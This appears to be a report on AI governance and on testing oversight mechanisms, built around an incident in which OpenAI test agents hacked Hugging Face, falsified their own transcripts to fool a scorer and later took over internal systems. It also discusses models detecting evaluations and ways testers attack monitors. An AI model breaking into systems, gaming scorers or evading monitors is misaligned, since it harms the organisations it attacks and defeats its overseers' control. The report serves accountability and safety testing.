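Legal experts disagree about whether this was a "serious incident" that OpenAI had to report to the European Commission's AI Office under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was, but that future incidents might not qualify. Fischer and Presta consider the question open because the attack caused no deaths or injuries, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property.

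Another dispute is whether Article 55 applies to the model involved. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the article's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible. That argument doesn't cover the whole incident, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also executed code on Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. OpenAI could reply that it was running Sol in an internal test with reduced safeguards, not as a product.

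The AI Office could not have enforced the duty in July. Tech Policy Press explains that the obligations had applied since the previous year, but the Commission could investigate and impose fines only from 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal information requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August.

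In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The EU AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes the requests as an investigation.

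The AI Office could ask these questions because it already knew about the incident. A clear duty to report matters more when a company would otherwise stay silent. The threshold for reporting has remained uncertain in later cases too. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI was in contact with the office about the more recently discovered "RubyGems" incident but had not filed a formal report. OpenAI did file a report after outside researchers discovered that its agents had taken over a German wiki.

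California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, so the most plausible ground for a report would have been the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The falsified transcripts nearly fit that description, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the clause also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and small tests of how to fool a scorer are weak evidence of that.

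### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for their analysis. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the incident because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

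The original plan was a single two-day visit, and OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided nearly all the transcripts from agents that had used the main board. The additional material led to substantial revisions. If the investigation had ended as planned, its conclusions would have rested on less than a quarter of the final set of transcripts, chosen by the company under investigation.

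OpenAI said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hiding the solutions more carefully would not stop agents that are looking for ways to fool the scorer.

The main objection to the investigation is its scope. It covered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, but not the May messages, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of safeguards, or how OpenAI investigated and responded. As a result, OpenAI is the only public source on who saw which warning and why nobody stopped the tests, the facts a forum would most need to hold the company accountable.

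OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers can't check this.

Another objection is that the investigators were not fully independent. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also knew that the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They still stand by their conclusions, praise OpenAI for being forthcoming, and regard the exercise as an excellent precedent.

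This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary investigation, which a company can refuse. It also supports GovAI's proposal to make independent investigations compulsory after serious incidents, since investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues found no deliberate deception by the reviewing agents but could not rule it out. They could have reduced this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis.

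### What one incident can establish

A single incident can prove that a particular failure is possible. The July incident made it much harder for developers to dismiss the idea that agents would falsify their own transcripts during a test.

One incident can't show how often a mechanism works. Investigators reconstructed most of what happened from the records, but at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with records being inadequate in up to 95% of incidents.

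Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts staff had correctly dismissed, but OpenAI's reports don't give the number of alerts. If hacking tests had set off 300 such alerts and only one came before a break-in, a rule to stop after every alert would have interrupted 299 harmless runs to prevent one attack. That could still be worthwhile if each pause used up only a few hours of computing time.

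The incident can't show which repair will work. OpenAI has tightened isolation, extended its monitoring, changed its training and rewritten its response rules. If nothing similar happens next year, that alone won't show which changes mattered.

The conditions were also unusual because safeguards were reduced and the model was exceptionally persistent. OpenAI later found in experiments that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could be more than 100 times lower when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent, such as the shop's, would do something similar.

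Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its models had also hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Other incidents may have gone undetected. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had the logs to analyse it, but a victim with weaker monitoring might never have noticed. The published cases may therefore make detection look more reliable than it is.

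## Testing whether the mechanisms work

A single incident can't show how often a mechanism works. Rather than wait for more incidents, a company can stage harmless situations in which the mechanism should act and count how often it does. This gives evidence of operation. Evidence of presence is easier to get, since an examiner can check in an afternoon that the stop switch, the log and the audit contract exist. Evidence of effect takes the longest to get because it requires comparing losses with and without the mechanism.

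### A verifier that checked nothing for fifty days

The verifier in Oswal and Cadeddu's log was supposed to keep rechecking the log's signatures and links, but for fifty days it checked nothing while its status read "ready". At the shop's volume, about 16,700 refund decisions would be made in that time. Two other mechanisms had the same flaw. No program evaluated the alerts in a catalogue, and the readiness check could never report a failure. In all three cases, the absence of errors was taken as proof of health.

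The remedy is a positive check, which reports a component as healthy only when there is evidence that it has done its job. The shop's log grows by about 140 entries an hour, so if the verifier reports how many entries it has checked, a count of zero should raise an alarm. But a verifier that opened every entry and approved them all would still report the right count, so the shop should also put one altered entry a day into a test copy of the log and see whether the verifier flags it. Every morning, the result should go to a named person who treats a missing message as a failure. This would have exposed the disconnected verifier in about a day.

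Oswal and Cadeddu also run their internal agents through the controls they sell. They concede that this doesn't show the controls are correct, because a flawed mechanism is still flawed when its makers use it.

### Planting faults

A seeded test plants known faults and counts how many the mechanism catches. The tester needs an answer key that records which faults took effect, because a fault that never took effect shouldn't count as a miss. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a practical method that leaves the agent's own code unchanged. Small programs sit between an agent and its tools, its model and other agents. They can delay a reply by about 15 seconds, make the agent repeat a call, or send a task to the wrong agent, and they record each fault in a separate file. At the shop, such a program could remove an earlier refund from the result of an order look-up.

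A test also needs correct cases, as in the auditor's re-test of the refund agent. *BTAE* (2026) compares eight ways of controlling AI agents' software work, using 14 types of fault, 40 cases of each, and 60 valid pieces of work. One of the eight accepted all 560 faulty cases. The test deliberately included two fault types that the checks were not designed to catch, which is sensible because real faults may also fall outside the checks' coverage. Testers should also report results by fault type. A mechanism that caught every fault of 13 types and none of the fourteenth would score 93% overall, but anyone who found the gap could exploit it every time.

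Detecting a fault is useful only if it leads to a response. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) recommends reporting how many planted faults the system detects within a set number of steps, and how often a fix follows within a further set number of steps. It also recommends counting how many actions the system allowed, rewrote or blocked, because a system that blocks many actions can appear to recover well.

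Testers can also attack the controls themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests trying to stay just below the threshold for an automatic stop, or to talk the human reviewer into approving something. If an attack succeeds and the record doesn't show how, that counts as a second finding. For example, if a tester gets two $75 payments for one order past the shop's $100 limit and the log doesn't link them, the shop has to fix the log as well as the limit.

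The fourth of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is to validate and secure monitors. The agencies would have organisations use AI systems to attack their own controls in tests only where actions outside the test's limits couldn't harm critical systems. The July incident, which began as a hacking test, is a good reason for that restriction. According to Johnson, the agencies also caution against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI systems.

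### How many trials are enough

If a mechanism misses a share *p* of faults, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*^(−*pn*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so:

upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

After 60 trials without a miss, the limit is 5%, and after 300 it is 1%. The approximation is rough for small tests. For ten trials it gives 30%, but the exact figure is 26%.

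A test that requires a perfect score can reject a good mechanism. A mechanism that misses 1% of faults has only a 55% chance of catching all 60. A larger test can allow some misses and support a similar conclusion. With up to eight misses in 300 trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is just under 5%, and a mechanism that misses 1% of faults would pass more than 99% of the time.

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. A mechanism that misses 5% of faults has about a 5% chance of catching all 60 faults in a run of 60 trials, but repeating the test up to ten times raises the chance of at least one such run to about 38%.

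The trials must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one gift-card fault may provide little more evidence than one trial, because a mechanism that catches the first version will probably catch the rest.

### When a clean result misleads

The 3/*n* limit allows for chance, but not for differences between planted and real faults. If 20% of real faults are unlike anything in the test and the mechanism misses half of those, it misses at least 10% of real faults, even if it caught all 300 planted ones. More trials of the same sort wouldn't reveal this. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) uses 60,000 synthetic cases from five sectors to test a control system for company agents. Catching every fault in that many cases would put the limit at 0.005%, but only for cases like those in the test.

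How testers create the planted cases can affect results far more than chance does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a monitor that OpenAI had used in production and found that it missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful planted attacks, depending on how the testers had produced them (*Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, 2026). Applying such results to real use requires a separate argument that the planted cases resemble real ones. Griffin, Makins and colleagues describe making that argument convincingly as an open problem (*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, 2026).

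The shop can compare planted errors with real ones, which a developer preparing for attacks that have never happened cannot do. It can take a random sample of past refund requests, use bank records to find the ones it should have refused, and see how many of those its controls stopped at the time. If the controls stop 90% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch.

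The system may also recognise the test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Clerks can do the same if every planted refund request comes from a customer with no order history. The shop could check by giving someone 50 planted and 50 real requests in random order and asking which are which. A score near 50% would suggest that the planted requests blend in, at least for that person, while 90% would mean that the shop needs more realistic ones.

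A test can also measure what a mechanism can do without measuring how it performs in everyday use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes, in a controlled experiment, instructing an AI system to sabotage research or insert hidden weaknesses and counting how many attempts the organisation's oversight catches. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved in real work.

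Test results also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, so a monitor that passed its test on last year's agents may do worse on this year's.

### Unannounced drills

Seeded tests suit software, which can handle hundreds of cases. Drills test whether people respond, but a company can run only a few. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for governing companies' AI agents, calls for quarterly drills of override and stop powers, recording how long each one takes. It also recommends shutting down agents and feeding them corrupted tool results, to expose "mechanisms that exist only on paper".

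The shop could run a faulty copy of the agent that sends its payments to a test account, and time how long staff take to stop it. Suppose four drills take 12, 15, 20 and 95 minutes, the last on a Sunday evening. At $400 a minute, the cost of the faulty update considered earlier, a real fault would cost the shop $6,000 in 15 minutes, $8,000 in 20 and $38,000 in 95. An announced drill on a Tuesday morning would not have revealed the slow Sunday response. One manager should still know about each drill in advance, so that staff don't cut off the real payment system or call the police.

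Four drills are too few to estimate reliably how often responses fail. Even if all four succeed, up to 53% of real responses could fail, at 95% confidence. Drills are more useful for finding out why a response was slow.

Operators can also test whether an agent follows their corrections. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military AI agents, proposes issuing small, harmless corrections during operations, such as moving a secondary sensor slightly, and checking that the agent complies. These commands must look exactly like routine ones, because otherwise an agent could obey the tests while resisting corrections that matter.

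### From an event to a regulator

A mechanism can perform well and still contribute little because another one further along fails. Suppose that AI agents cause 1,000 events that a regulator should hear about. Logs record 95% of them, staff notice 60% of the recorded events, they escalate 50% of those they notice, and the company reports 70% of those they escalate:

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ 0.20

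About 200 (20%) of the 1,000 events reach the regulator. Perfect logging would raise the share only to 21%, while increasing the escalation rate from 50% to 75% would raise it to 30%.

This multiplication works only if each rate describes the events that reached that stage. Suppose half of the events are serious. Staff notice 90% of serious events and 30% of minor ones, or 60% overall. In a separate exercise with a random mix of events, they escalate 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the minor ones, or 50% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 30%. But staff notice and escalate 39% of all recorded events, because most of the events they notice in real work are serious.

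It is safer to follow planted events from beginning to end. If 20 out of 100 get through every stage, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%. The regulator has to agree to the test in advance, or the company must stop it just before sending the report.

### Layers with a shared cause of failure

Companies often install several controls so that one catches what another misses. If two layers each miss 10% of faults and fail independently, both miss only 1%. But the shop's agent and its clerk both read the order database, so a missing phone refund deceives them both. If a shared blind spot covers 5% of faults, and the layers otherwise fail independently, the results are much worse:

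| Layers, each missing 10% | Faults that pass all of them, if independent | Faults that pass all of them, with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third layer that reads the same database adds almost nothing. Connecting the phone records would help more.

Shared causes of failure are common in AI oversight. According to Oswal and Cadeddu, the most common approach is to put checks inside the agent's own program, but the team that changes the agent also changes the checks, in the same release and under the same pressure. Monitors have a similar weakness. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build them from their own internal models. A monitor may then miss behaviour that a related model treats as normal.

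Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands also shows some dependence between human and automated checks. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, proposes switching off the upper layers to see whether the lower one prevents the harm on its own, but leaves this test to future work. The test would show whether a layer can work without the others, but not how often layers fail together. To measure that, the shop should send the same 300 faults through each layer separately. If two layers each miss 30 and their failures are independent, they should have about three missed faults in common. Sixteen in common would suggest a shared cause, and examining those faults would help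 to find it.

### Measuring the effect

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a mechanism, so researchers have to compare the result with a substitute.

| Design | Substitute | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised rollout | Orders, teams or shops that chance left without the mechanism | Controls inside a company | The mechanism may affect both groups |
| Before and after | The same company earlier | Changes that reach everyone at once | Something else may have changed too |
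| States with different start dates | States whose law has not begun | Laws about local conduct | Developers act the same way everywhere |

In a randomised rollout, the shop could apply a new refund check to a random half of its orders. It should randomise by order rather than by request, so that a customer who asks twice about the same order stays in one group. If each group has 5,000 refunds, and 50 are wrong in the group without the check but only 25 in the group with it, the error rate is half a percentage point lower with the check. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.16 to 0.84 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

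The result will understate the effect if clerks learn from the checked refunds and handle the others better too. A chain of 40 shops could avoid this by introducing the check shop by shop in random order, and every shop would eventually get it. But the sample would then be 40 shops, however many refunds each one pays. Regulators can randomise too, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed.

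A before-and-after study is simpler but easier to misread. A shop that averages 100 wrong refunds a month may have 120 in an unlucky month, buy a new control, and return to 100. The control would seem to have reduced errors by 17% even if it had no effect. Several months of earlier data and a comparison with similar shops would help. If errors fall from 100 to 70 in this shop and from 100 to 85 in shops without the control, the better estimate is that the control prevents 15 errors a month, not 30.

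Laws that start at different times allow the same comparison between states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois follow a year later. But a developer usually offers the same model everywhere. If California's law makes the developer more careful, Texans benefit too, and comparing the two states would show no effect. Companies may also prepare before a law starts. The method suits New York City's law on hiring software better, because researchers could compare changes in hiring there with changes in nearby cities.

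### Rare harms, self-selection and misleading counts

Experiments are least useful for the rare, severe harms that people fear most. If one shop in 1,000 suffers a disastrous loss each year and a control halves that risk, a one-year experiment would need about 47,000 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. So researchers must study more frequent outcomes, such as near misses and response times in drills, and give reasons to believe that these predict disasters.

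Most companies choose their own controls, which makes simple comparisons between adopters and non-adopters unreliable. Suppose 100 careful shops each make 50 wrong refunds a month and 100 careless ones each make 150. If 80 careful and 20 careless shops adopt a control that has no effect, the adopters average 70 wrong refunds and the others 130. The control appears to prevent 46% of errors. The bias can also go the other way, because a company may buy controls after a disaster.

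Incident counts can rise because detection has improved. If a company detects 20% of 200 incidents one year and 50% of 120 the next, its count rises from 40 to 60 while the true number falls by 40%. Johnson reports that many of the AI developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred in the summer of 2026. A company that improves its monitoring will probably find more of these escapes and look worse than one that doesn't. Companies can correct for this by planting incidents and measuring what share their monitors catch. In the example above, if monitors catch 20% of planted incidents in the first year and 50% in the second, dividing each year's count by its catch rate gives estimates of 200 and 120. Two-list estimates can provide a further check.

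People may also change their behaviour to improve a measure. If the shop pays a bonus for fewer wrong refunds, clerks can earn it by refusing every doubtful request, and honest customers lose money. The shop should also count wrong refusals, and someone who doesn't receive the bonus should do both counts. A regulator that praises companies for low incident counts gives them a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

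### Frameworks for judging AI governance

Some researchers try to judge whole governance systems rather than single mechanisms. Rost asks six questions about each system. Are its decisions publicly justified? Does someone have to answer for failures? Can outsiders correct or stop the AI? Can affected people contest decisions? Does authority sit at the right level? Does the system survive when one part fails? The answers range from "strong" to "failing".

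Rost applies the questions to six cases, including software used in US criminal sentencing, US regulation of medical devices, and AI developers' voluntary commitments. Accountability is strong for medical devices, where the regulator can order recalls and withdraw approval. It is strained for sentencing software, partly because trade secrets block access to information. Across the cases, public justification and the ability to contest decisions tend to be weaker than the ability to correct a system.

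Rost alone made all 36 ratings and presents the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. The six cases also can't separate two explanations for weak governance of the most capable AI. The systems may be too capable for people to oversee, or the institutions may be poorly designed. A rating of "strong" requires institutions that function, but the framework doesn't measure whether those institutions reduce harm.

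Chaturvedi and colleagues organise accountability into four layers: a system's origins, its application logic, human oversight, and governance with redress. They call this a synthesis of earlier research, not a validated tool. They also found no shared measures of accountability. Technical studies measure false statements and bias, but governance studies do not measure oversight or redress. Without shared measures, it is hard to compare two companies, or one company from year to year.

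The proposal by monika_j and Hobbhahn is narrower and easier to test. Independent evaluators would work inside a developer and examine six claims about its monitoring, including that monitors cover all internal uses of AI, would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and are trustworthy. Seeded tests could refute the detection claim, and an inventory of agents could refute the coverage claim. Apollo Research recently conducted the first pilot towards such an evaluation, at OpenAI. More generally, NIST (2026) said in March that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use were nascent.

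### An evaluation plan for the refund agent

The shop is deciding whether to keep a new check that searches for earlier refunds, including those made by phone. In the earlier audit, six of ten errors repeated a refund already made by phone, so the check might prevent about 60 of the 100 wrong payments a month. It costs 10 cents per decision, or $1,000 a month, including clerks' time on the refunds it stops. The test lasts two months, and the finance director approves the criteria before it starts.

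| Question | Test | Cost | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the check connected? | An auditor traces ten phone refunds into it | $100 | Any of the ten is missing |
| Does it catch double refunds? | Staff plant 300 varied cases among real requests, with payments going to a test account | $600 | The agent pays more than eight |
| Does it obstruct honest customers? | A clerk rechecks every refund it stops | In the running cost | It stops more than 1% of correct refunds |
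| Can staff stop the agent? | Four unannounced drills, one at a weekend | $500 | Any drill takes more than 20 minutes |
| Can an outsider explain a payment? | A proof drill on 30 random cases | $700 | More than one case remains unexplained |
| Does the shop save money? | Half of all orders, chosen at random, get the check; the auditor compares both groups with bank statements | $1,000 | The 95% interval for monthly savings includes figures below the $1,000 running cost |

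Each group will contain about 10,000 decisions, as many as the shop makes in a normal month. If the shop pays 60 double refunds in the unchecked group and 10 in the checked group, the check saves about $4,000 a month, with an interval of roughly $2,700 to $5,300, and passes. If it pays 60 and 45, the estimated saving of $1,200 is still above the running cost, but the check fails because the interval extends below zero.

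If the check fails the savings test, the shop drops it. If it fails the test with planted refunds, or staff take too long in a drill, the agent may propose refunds but not issue them until someone fixes the problem and repeats the test. The shop reruns the planted cases whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the order database changes.

The tests cost $2,900. If the check works as well as in the first example, the shop also loses about $3,000 in net savings during the randomised comparison, because half of the orders go without the check for two months. That brings the cost of the comparison to $4,000. If the check achieves nothing, the comparison saves the shop about $10,000 in the first year, because the shop stops paying for the check after two months. Over that year, the comparison is worth its cost if the shop thinks the chance that the check achieves nothing is above about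 29%.
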